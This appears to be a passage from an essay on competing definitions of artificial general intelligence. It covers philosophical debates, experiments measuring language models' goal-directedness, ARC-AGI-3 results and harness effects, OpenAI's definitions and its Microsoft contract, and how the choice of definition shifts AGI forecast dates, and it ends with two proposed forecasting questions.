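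They then sort the evidence into levels. The lowest requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. Johnson mentions an experiment from March 2025 in which judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, much more often than they did the actual humans. The expert level requires winning gold medals at olympiads and solving PhD-level problems in several fields. The highest requires revolutionary discoveries, which very few people make. The researchers think that the best models have reached the expert level, and that we would credit a person with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

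The Comment accepts that models lack autonomy. In a passage that a reader quotes under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, it grants that models don't form independent goals and that even coding agents typically act only when a user sets them a task. But it says that "intelligence does not require autonomy", and compares the models to the Oracle of Delphi, understood as a system that gives accurate answers only when asked. The Comment is in effect using the many-goals definition, where the goals are human cognitive tasks and other people supply all of them.

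Will Conner, the reader who quotes the passage, finds it plausible that a generally intelligent system must be able to form new goals in new situations, and complains that the Comment gives almost no argument against this. He's right that the oracle only illustrates the Comment's claim, but the illustration is useful. We could describe a situation to an oracle and ask which goals would be worth pursuing in it. If the oracle answered well, it could work out new goals without adopting them. Only someone who thinks that intelligence requires adopting them would still say that it lacked something.

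Another reader, Daniel Story, notices an inconsistency. The Comment defines AGI by what people can do, but accuses critics of bias towards humans when they say that general intelligence requires a body. Controlling a body is one of the things people can do, and a model that handles only text can pass only if we leave it out of the tasks. Majumdar would say that the question has no answer until we choose the tasks.

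### Should it matter how a model works?

The philosopher Tim Maudlin, also commenting under the Daily Nous article, repeats the objection from the giant look-up table. He adds that when we infer intelligence from behaviour, we are looking for the best explanation, so we should take everything we know into account. A shopper can usually tell at a glance that an apple grew on a tree, but a glance is no longer enough if the shopper learns that many people have been making convincing imitations. Similarly, an essay may be good evidence that a person is intelligent, but weaker evidence that a machine trained to write like a person is intelligent.

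Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to Nature, argues that we have no need to credit language models with intelligence. We don't fully understand how human minds work, he says, but we know that language models work by statistical optimisation of token prediction, and this explains what they do. Before crediting a system with intelligence, he would require evidence that its known mechanism can't fully explain its behaviour.

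That requirement is too strong because it would make intelligence depend on our ignorance. If neuroscientists explained every human thought by the activity of neurons, people would fail Vannacci's test even though they hadn't changed. Knowing how developers trained a model also doesn't tell us how it found a particular proof, just as knowing that humans evolved doesn't tell us how Kasparov chose his moves. Maudlin's version is better because it treats the mechanism as evidence rather than as an explanation that rules out intelligence.

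*Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, is the longer version of another reply in Nature. It gives an example of how different processes can produce similar answers. People and language models often gave news sources the same reliability ratings but used different criteria. Where the evidence was thin or mixed, people frequently withheld judgement or lowered their confidence, while the models tended to give confident ratings.

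This is a real weakness, but a tester could find it without looking inside the model. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses three, and a player may decline to answer. Answering gains points on average only if the player has more than a 75% chance of being right. An overconfident model would answer too often and score lower than a person who knew when to decline. The example shows that we need more varied tests, which would already be advisable under the many-goals definition.

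Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite Legg and Hutter for the older, more demanding meaning of AGI, and they count autonomous goal-directed behaviour among its requirements. They say that today's models lack persistent goals, struggle with long tasks and depend on people to set and check their work. But Legg and Hutter don't require an agent to think of its own tasks. The claim about long tasks has also dated quickly, since even METR's lowest estimate of the length of tasks GPT-5.6 Sol can complete was about 11 hours of human work.

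In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Salvaggio (2026) traces the Comment's claim to functionalism, a theory of mind that has influenced AI since Turing's time. Legg and Hutter also describe their approach as functional, so anyone who rejects the Comment for its functionalism should also reject their definition, whatever the models can do.

### Uneven abilities

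Other critics doubt that test scores are good evidence. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) defends the view that AGI is impossible. It argues that recent audits of benchmark methods seriously undermine the claim that rising scores show progress towards general abilities. If the audits are right, they remove one reason to believe in AGI without showing that it is impossible.

*What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) argues more narrowly that higher scores don't show that a model meets the structural requirements for general intelligence, because the available tests don't cover all those requirements. This caution is reasonable for any finite set of tests.

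*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) adopts the many-goals definition. It expects AI systems to be superhuman at some tasks and worse than people at others, sometimes within a single field, so it rejects the idea that intelligence lies on a single scale. Whether such a system does better overall than a person with more even abilities depends on how much weight each goal gets, as in the comparison between the specialist and the generalist. Much of the disagreement about today's models could therefore come from people who accept the same facts but care about different tasks.

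### Do models pursue the goals that people give them?

A model can fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't use the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it as

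goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result the model's abilities allow − random result)

A score of 1 means the model makes full use of its abilities, and 0 means it does no better than chance. A model with weak abilities can still score 1.

In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of the available blocks. Each block is between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model can measure it any number of times, but the readings are noisy. For a 10 cm block, a single reading is typically off by about 1 cm, and the average of nine readings by about a third of that. Everitt and colleagues tested how well the model can measure in a separate task, where it only had to estimate the height of one block. They then simulated how tall its tower would be if it measured just as carefully in the larger task.

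For example, two randomly chosen blocks make a tower of 15 cm on average. If a model could reach 16.8 cm with the accuracy it showed in the separate task but reaches only 16.2 cm, its score is 1.2 divided by 1.8, or about 0.67.

The researchers used three other tasks:

- In the first, the model knew the heights and had to divide the blocks into two towers as nearly equal as possible.
- In the second, it also had to build the towers, while a fifth of its actions went wrong at random and a fifth of the updates it received came with an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia.
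- In the third, it had to measure the blocks as well.

They ran each task 30 times with three, four and five blocks, on eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

Most of the models didn't make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and the results are consistent with both using their abilities fully. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, took no more and built a poor pair of towers. GPT-4o built specified towers almost perfectly, but did no better than the other models when it also had to plan them.

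Everitt and colleagues considered whether the models got worse as the conversation grew longer. When they led the Gemini models through the same steps one at a time in a single conversation, the models generally did better than when they were given the whole task at once. Encouragement helped somewhat but didn't close most of the gap. Gemini 2.0 Flash did better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter.

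The models' ranking stayed roughly the same across the tasks, which suggests that the measure captures something stable about each model. A low score doesn't necessarily mean that a model lacks goals. Developers may have trained a model to keep its answers short or finish quickly, and a model that pursued those goals would take fewer measurements. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only the goals they gave the models in the instructions. They ran the experiment in March and April 2025, so the results don't show how the models of late 2026 would do.

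A more recent experiment examines a model's internals as well as its behaviour. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, find its way to a goal square on a grid with walls. The model made more mistakes on larger grids and on grids with more walls, but rotating or mirroring a grid made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time.

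The researchers then removed the door but left the key, which was now useless. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. On other grids, two equally short routes led to the goal and a useless key lay on one of them. The model collected that key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs, compared with 75.5% on identical grids without a key.

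The model could see the whole grid, so unlike a person who picks up a key just in case, it had no reason to expect a hidden door. Its behaviour looks more like that of a rat that keeps pressing a lever out of habit after it has stopped wanting the food. But the model wasn't acting on habit alone. Arghal and colleagues could decode from its internal activity a rough map with its own position and the goal, as well as plans several moves ahead, and its moves broadly agreed with the map. The model seems to have pursued the goal but was easily distracted.

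In both experiments, the researchers chose the goals. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) instead let five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, choose which goals to pursue. People explored gradually, learned to achieve a range of goals, and differed from one another. Most models found one solution and kept using it, or did surprisingly badly, and copies of the same model behaved similarly.

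These results partly support both Sutton and Quattrociocchi and colleagues, since the models were poor at choosing goals the way people do. But differing from people doesn't necessarily mean lacking intelligence. An agent that maximises a single reward should keep using a solution as long as no other brings more reward. Whether the models' behaviour was a mistake depends on what the task was supposed to reward.

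### Working out the goal of a game

ARC-AGI-3 tests an ability that falls between following a stated goal and choosing one freely. It is a set of turn-based games released in March 2026 by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded. The games have no instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and what counts as winning by trying things and seeing what changes. The score depends on how efficiently the player does this compared with people. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people can solve all the games, while the best model around the time of release, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. The foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the newer model of that name scored 30.16% in July.

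*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness on the same day in September.

A harness is the software that connects a model to a task. A language model by itself only turns text into more text, so the harness gives it the state of the game, passes on its moves, and determines how much of the earlier play stays in its input. If the model learns on move 20 that touching a red square is fatal, but that information has dropped out of its input by move 300, it may have to learn it again. The Standard harness doesn't depend on which company made the model, and ARC Prize treats results from it as the fair comparison. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed to manage the model's input.

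Both of Astra's scores, including the 62.7%, came from the model running with a harness, without which it couldn't make a single move. The Next Web's headline about the difference between the scores, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (2026), is therefore too simple. For Legg and Hutter, an agent is just its policy, and here the model and the harness produce that policy together. By their definition, Astra with one harness and Astra with the other are two different agents, each with its own score.

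It would also be odd to call the higher score fake because it relies on better memory. People use their own memories when they play the games, and we don't subtract the points this earns them. A better reason for caution is that some of the system's skill may have come from its designers, which matters in Chollet's account of intelligence. If OpenAI's features help with any long task, they are like a notebook that someone takes to every job, but if they suit these games particularly well, part of the credit belongs to the engineers. Running the same model and harness, unchanged, on quite different long tasks would help to settle this.

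Astra's 62.7% score with the Standard harness is better for comparing it with another company's model, while its 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness is more relevant to what OpenAI's whole system can do. In *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI says that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3", meaning that the test has almost no room left to show improvement. That is true with the Provider Adapter harness, but with the Standard one Astra still misses more than a third of the possible score.

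ARC Prize says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI. That caution makes sense under both definitions. Working out an unknown goal from experience is close to what Legg and Hutter ask of an agent, and ARC-AGI-3 tests this many times, but always in the same kind of simple game. The single-reward definition requires one rich world, which a set of short games doesn't provide. The system also doesn't choose to play, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that it has goals of its own.

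### Three systems compared

AlphaZero learned each board game separately, and DeepMind also trained its successor, MuZero, separately for each game. Patel passed on a question from the philosopher Toby Ord, who wondered whether MuZero's training meant that reinforcement learning can teach a system only one thing at a time. Sutton answered that DeepMind hadn't been trying to build one agent for all the games. He said that a person lives in one world, and that chess is just one of the situations that come up in it. This is a good defence of reinforcement learning as a method, but AlphaZero was never trained in a world with such varied situations.

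A language model that only answers questions can help with a far wider range of tasks, such as repairing a bicycle or contesting a parking fine, but a person has to do the work, notice what went wrong and ask another question. The same model with the same weights can become an agent if a company gives it a harness with tools. It can then file the appeal against the fine, read the reply and try again. Whether a model is generally intelligent may therefore depend on how someone runs it.

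The single-reward definition is harder to apply to such an agent. As with the casino, we could count its many training tasks as one environment, but the agent starts most of them afresh, so its choices in one task rarely affect the next. A better test would put the agent in charge of a small shop for a year and reward it only for profit. It would have to deal with suppliers, complaints and a broken freezer, and we could compare its profit with what good human managers earn from similar shops.

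| System | Success at many goals | Maximising one reward in a rich world | Goals of its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, trained on one game | Fails. It is superb at that game and useless at anything else. | Fails. It is very good at earning its reward, but a board game is not a rich world. | It picks moves because they lead to a win, but its designers chose winning as the goal. |
| Language model that only answers questions | Passes if the goals are mostly ones that good answers can achieve. Fails if they include acting over time or controlling a body. | Not shown. It usually gets no reward in use and acts only through the people who read its answers. | Sutton says it has none. The San Diego researchers say it doesn't need any. |
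| Model run as an agent with tools | The strongest candidate of the three. Its abilities are broad but uneven, so the verdict depends on how much each task counts. | Not shown. It would need a long test with one reward, such as the year in the shop. | It pursues goals that people give it, with lapses. Whether it has any of its own is unsettled. |

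## Which definition do AGI forecasts use, and how much does it move the date?

Whether today's strongest models are generally intelligent depends on how much weight each task gets and whether a system needs goals of its own. Anyone who forecasts a date for AGI has to settle both questions and decide how well the system must perform. Companies, researchers and forecasters have chosen differently, so their dates often refer to different events.

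### OpenAI's definition and its contract

OpenAI defined AGI in its 2018 Charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The goals that count are therefore the ones people pay for. The Charter doesn't specify which humans the systems have to outperform, or whether "most" refers to jobs, hours or wages. A system that outperformed people at every well-paid desk job might meet the definition if "most" is measured by wages but not if it is measured by jobs.

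"Highly autonomous" is a condition on agency. OpenAI may mean that the systems can work without supervision, as an accountant might for months on a goal the client chose, in which case an AGI needs no goals of its own. It may instead mean that the systems decide what to pursue, which does require goals of their own. An oracle that only answers questions meets neither condition.

OpenAI uses this definition in a promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first, and to start helping it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". The promise therefore depends on a forecast, which requires knowing what counts as success.

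OpenAI has also used a looser definition. Its web page *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans" and doesn't mention work or autonomy, so an oracle might qualify. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), the principles that chief executive Sam Altman published that year are more about the present than about a future AGI.

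The term "AGI" also affected OpenAI's contract with Microsoft for several years. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) traces the changes through press reports and company statements. Under the terms in force from 2019, OpenAI apparently decided for itself whether it had reached AGI. In October 2025 the companies announced that some of Microsoft's exclusive rights would last until AGI, and that an independent panel would check any claim by OpenAI to have reached it. In April 2026 they made Microsoft's licence non-exclusive and stopped tying the remaining payments to technological milestones. The published terms don't explain why, but the original arrangement had an obvious problem, since it let a company with money at stake judge whether it had met a vague standard.

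### Capabilities without agency

Some early definitions of AGI also mentioned autonomy. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) reports that Legg suggested the term to Goertzel in 2001 for a book title. The book described AGI systems as having "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control". Researchers at Google DeepMind, where Legg now works, have since moved away from that condition.

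*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at DeepMind, proposes judging AGI by a system's capabilities rather than by the processes behind them. Its scale runs from Emerging through Competent, Expert and Virtuoso to Superhuman. A Competent AGI does at least as well as half of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. The paper rates the chatbots of the time as Emerging. It puts autonomy on a separate scale, so a system could be a Competent AGI even if people used it only as a tool.

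In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) use "AGI" for a system that matches the median human on most cognitive tasks. They equate this with Competent AGI, but their standard may be easier to meet. The median adult can't draft a good contract, so a system that drafts poor ones could match the median adult without coming close to the median lawyer.

Legg and Hutter are among the co-authors, and the paper uses their measure of universal intelligence as an informal guide. Intelligence is a continuum on that measure, so Genewein and colleagues see no need for a precise threshold. That is reasonable in a paper about what might come after AGI, but a forecaster needs a threshold. They also point out that human performance is a moving target, because people do better as their tools improve. In the extreme case, people could match a superintelligence at any task by building one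 and asking it for help. A forecasting question therefore has to specify which tools people may use.

Burnell and colleagues, with Legg again among them, divide general intelligence into ten faculties:

- perception
- generation, which includes producing speech, text and movements
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, or knowing about and controlling one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning
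- problem solving
- social cognition

They would compare a system with a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. A system that beat the sample's median in all ten faculties would probably do well in many real situations, but they don't say it would be an AGI. Their framework doesn't cover a system's tendencies, such as its willingness to take risks. They think existing tests aren't good enough to apply the framework, especially for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

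*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires an AI to match or exceed "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It tests ten domains taken from a leading theory of human intelligence, each worth 10%, and sets the pass mark for AGI at 100%. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but none for storing long-term memories.

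*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that adding up domain scores lets great strength in one domain hide a complete lack of ability in another. This can't happen at the pass mark of 100%, which requires full marks in every domain, but it can badly mislead forecasters who extrapolate from lower totals. The total rose by 30 points in the 29 months between the releases of GPT-4 and GPT-5, and at that rate it would reach 100% in early 2029. But the scores for speed and for storing and retrieving memories didn't improve over that period, so extending each domain's trend separately gives a total that never reaches 100%.

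### The questions that forecasters answer

In the largest surveys of AI researchers, respondents forecast "high-level machine intelligence", which will exist when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The threshold is high because it covers every task. "Unaided" means without human help, and the definition doesn't require machines to choose their own goals.

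Metaculus, a forecasting website where anyone can build up a track record, has two questions about AGI. The first concerns "weakly general AI", a single system that must pass four tests. It must pass a Turing test in text and score at least 90% on questions that depend on working out what a pronoun refers to. It must match the top quarter of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data. It must also learn to explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play. The limits on practice for the exam and the game partly meet Chollet's objection to tests of skill alone.

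The question about the "first general AI system" sets harder criteria. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test that includes images and sound. It must also answer exam questions in dozens of subjects, solve programming problems and, with suitable robotic hardware, assemble a complicated model car from instructions.

The Forecasting Research Institute asks a panel of experts, and "superforecasters" with excellent records on other questions, when most of the panel will agree that AGI exists. Its definition requires a system to be better than 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

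These definitions don't form a single scale from easy to hard. A system could meet the institute's demanding standard in every desk job and still fail the harder Metaculus question because it couldn't build the car.

The table gives the latest median dates and an older date for "full automation of labour", which means machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

| Who answered, and when | What has to exist | Median date |
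|---|---|---|
| Metaculus forecasters, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Metaculus forecasters, July 2026 | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |
| AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts, December 2024 | High-level machine intelligence | 2042 |
| Superforecasters, April–May 2026 | AGI as the Forecasting Research Institute defines it | 2047, if it arrives before 2100 |
| Experts, April–May 2026 | The same | 2050, if it arrives before 2100 |
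| AI researchers, 2023 | Full automation of labour | 2116 |

All of these people answered before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, so none of the dates takes it into account.

The experts' date of 2050 is their median estimate assuming AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert gives an 80% chance that it will, so the implied chance of AGI by 2050 is only about 40%. The chance reaches 50% after 2050, when 62.5% of the conditional probability has passed (0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5). This calculation is approximate, because the two medians may come from different people, but it means that the gap between the experts and Metaculus is wider than the table suggests.

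### Why no forecast uses reward maximisation

None of these definitions equates AGI with maximising a single reward. Genewein and colleagues come closest by informally using universal intelligence, which adds up rewards, but over all computable environments. Burnell and colleagues include reinforcement learning only as one of several ways a system should be able to learn.

The main reason is probably that Silver and colleagues' definition describes what intelligence is for without setting an observable threshold for how much reward is enough. The threshold can't be the maximum possible reward, because nobody knows what that is in a rich world, and Sutton doubts that any agent could reach it. To write a question that can resolve, a forecaster would have to choose a reward, an environment and an amount.

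Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, has proposed a test that specifies all three. He would give an AI $100,000 and see whether it could turn this into $1 million. The result would be easy to check, but a trading program that only reacted to prices might pass. Raising the target to $1 billion wouldn't necessarily help, because we don't know of any sum that only a generally intelligent agent could earn. A forecasting question based on this test could therefore be resolved, but it would be about when an AI can earn a given sum, which may not require general intelligence.

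The many-goals definition is much easier to turn into a forecast. A forecaster still has to choose the tasks and pass marks, but people already do many of those tasks, so their results are natural pass marks.

### Definition, respondents or survey date?

We can only tell how much a definition matters by comparing forecasts that are alike in other ways. On the same day, the forecast dates for the two Metaculus questions were just over four years apart, with about 1,800 forecasters on one question and 1,900 on the other. The definitions probably explain most of that gap, though the two groups of forecasters may not be exactly the same.

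The gap was much larger in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, where the median date was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for full automation of labour. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), says that full automation comes later because it requires economic deployment as well as capability. But the survey told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, in both questions. The only real difference is that the first question was about tasks and the second about occupations.

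An occupation consists largely of tasks, so if machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to see which occupation would take another 69 years to automate. The gap seems to show that respondents hadn't thought the matter through, and that wording can move a date by decades even when it hardly changes the event. Sarma and colleagues add that asking about the same definition in different ways can move the median by 10 to 15 years.

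Their report also gives two meanings for high-level machine intelligence. One is the survey's, in which machines outperform people at every task. The other comes from an older survey and sets a much lower standard, requiring machines to do most professions at least as well as a typical person. The researchers say that language models drafted most of the report and people then checked it, but the two meanings remained.

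Forecasts also depend heavily on when they were made. The median for high-level machine intelligence went from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in December 2024. For full automation, it went from 2164 to 2116 in a single year. Metaculus's median for AGI was about 2070 in 2020, about 2033 in early 2026 and October 2032 by July. That change of nearly 40 years is far larger than the four-year gap between Metaculus's two questions.

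Forecasts based on computing power have also moved earlier. In 2020, the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated a median date of around 2050 by comparing the growth of computing power with estimates of how much a brain uses. Analyses that put more recent data into such models give a date of around 2030, a shift of about 20 years that comes from new evidence rather than a new definition.

Sarma and colleagues mention an older pattern in which forecasters put AGI 15 to 25 years away no matter when they are asked, though the evidence comes from a small set of predictions. The dates from AI Impacts (about 18 years away when given) and the Forecasting Research Institute (21 to 24 years) still fit this pattern, but Metaculus's no longer do. The pattern is a reason not to treat 2042 or 2050 as a precise estimate, though it doesn't prove the surveys wrong.

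The choice of respondents made little difference in the one direct comparison. The Forecasting Research Institute put the same question to experts and superforecasters at the same time, and their medians were three years apart. But there can be a lot of disagreement within a group. In 2025 the institute asked experts how likely AI was, by 2040, to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which are famous problems in mathematics with a $1 million prize each. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less. There is little room for dispute about whether such a problem has been solved, so different definitions can't explain much of the disagreement.

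Metaculus's forecast of October 2032 and the experts' forecast of 2050 differ in their definitions, their respondents and how their questions resolve, so we can't say how much of the gap of more than 17 years comes from the definition.

These dates also cannot be used to work out how much difference agency makes, because none of the forecasts in the table requires a system to formulate and pursue its own goals. Sarma and colleagues list this "autonomous goal-pursuit" as a separate definition of AGI.

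### Yes and no for the same system

Aguilera Briones shows how one system can be an AGI under one definition and not under another. He considers the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks, and applies several definitions to it using evidence from 2024 and 2025:

- A definition that requires only better performance on some set of tasks can give the answer yes, if we accept the tasks that the claimant chose.
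- OpenAI's Charter gives no clear answer without evidence that the systems can replace workers across the economy.
- *Levels of AGI* puts the systems it rated at Emerging, below the level that most people mean by AGI.
- Hendrycks and colleagues' ten domains give the answer no, because the systems have serious gaps, such as in long-term memory.
- Chollet's approach also gives the answer no, because the best entry in a 2025 competition solved only 24% of a set of new puzzles that people find easy.

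Both the claim and the ten-domain test refer to a well-educated adult. Someone making the claim can choose the many tasks it covers, whereas the test requires success at everything on a fixed list. Aguilera Briones concludes that nobody can settle the claim until its supporters say which tasks and which standard they mean.

He chose and scored the definitions himself, and he acknowledges that nobody has checked whether other people would score them the same way. Some scores are debatable. For example, he gives OpenAI's Charter only a middling score for clarity about whether a system must be autonomous, because its position is "unstated". But the Charter explicitly requires "highly autonomous systems", though it doesn't specify how autonomous they must be.

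More evidence can't make two definitions mean the same thing, but it can show that a particular system meets both or neither. The best score on ARC-AGI-3, the latest test from Chollet's foundation, rose from under 1% to over 60% in about six months in 2026. If a system eventually passed all the tests on the list, people could still argue about definitions, but they would agree on whether that system is AGI.

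*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends watching for three dangerous abilities instead of trying to define the point at which AI becomes AGI: sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research. AI's abilities are uneven and won't all arrive at once, so a system could threaten national security long before it could do a household task such as folding clothes. This is good advice for a government trying to prevent particular disasters, but much less useful to someone choosing a career who wants to know how many kinds of work AI will be able to do.

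The definition of AGI may also affect what governments conclude. Sarma and colleagues report that in 2024 war games, players' policy recommendations varied greatly with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

### Two questions that could resolve

To find out how much a condition on agency moves the date, we could put two questions to the same people that are identical except for that condition. The first would be about outputs alone:

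> When will an independent body report that one AI system has matched the median professional in at least 90 of 100 desk jobs?

The body would need to publish its rules in advance. They might be:

- It draws the 100 occupations at random from an official list of jobs that are mainly non-physical.
- For each occupation, it writes ten assignments that would take an experienced person between a day and a week, and keeps them secret until the test.
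- Twenty people with at least five years' experience in the job do the same assignments. They may use ordinary office software but not AI.
- Judges mark all the work without knowing who or what produced it. The system matches the job if its average mark is at least as high as the median person's.
- The system uses the same model and harness in every job. People may give it the assignments but may not help with them.
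- The system gets no marks for an assignment if it breaks the rules.

A random draw gives a rare occupation the same chance of being picked as a common one. Someone could reasonably prefer a different weighting, whichever one is used, but at least everyone who answers would be forecasting the same thing.

The second question would add a test of agency:

> When will an independent body report that a system has met this standard and has also passed the community centre test?

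In the community centre test, the system manages a realistic simulated centre for six months, with people playing the visitors. It controls the budget, the bookings and the email, and its only instruction is to look after the centre. Twenty experienced managers each run the same simulated centre. To pass, the system has to do two things at least as well as the median manager.

The system has to choose worthwhile aims. It writes them down as it goes, and judges rate them without knowing who wrote them. This part is needed because goal-directed behaviour, as Lassiter and Bent describe it, includes forming objectives as well as achieving them.

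The system must also act because of its aims. The testers check this 20 times by making an aim pointless or blocking the usual way of achieving it, and making sure the system finds out. For example, if the system has decided to hold a concert and the band cancels while it is ordering chairs, it should find another band or stop ordering. If it keeps ordering chairs, it is acting out of habit rather than because of its aim.

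Some results would resolve the two questions differently:

| Evidence | Outputs alone | Outputs and agency |
|---|---|---|
| The system matches 93 jobs but does nothing at the centre until someone gives it a task. | Yes | No |
| It matches 93 jobs and chooses good aims but often keeps working on them after they become pointless. | Yes | No |
| It matches 93 jobs and passes both parts of the centre test. | Yes | Yes |
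| It matches 70 jobs and passes both parts of the centre test. | No | No |

A system can't pass the combined test without meeting the standard for outputs, so nobody should give the combined test an earlier date than outputs alone. If a forecaster answered 2031 for outputs alone and 2033 for outputs and agency, the agency condition would add two years to that person's forecast. It would be wise to show people these two questions together, since the researchers in the 2023 survey gave such different dates for tasks and occupations.

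There is good reason to expect a small gap. A company could add a standing instruction to the harness to look for useful things to do, and this might be enough to make a system that waits for orders find its own work. But anyone who shares Sutton's view that today's models can't learn on the job should expect a larger gap, because a good manager learns a lot in six months about what the visitors want.

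Passing wouldn't prove that the system's goals were its own in every sense, since the testers told it to look after the centre and its developers trained it to follow instructions. But the human managers also got their instructions from someone else, and we would still say that holding a concert was their idea. Anyone who thinks real agency requires goals that no designer or employer had any part in would have to say what a system could do to show it had such goals before using that view in a forecast.
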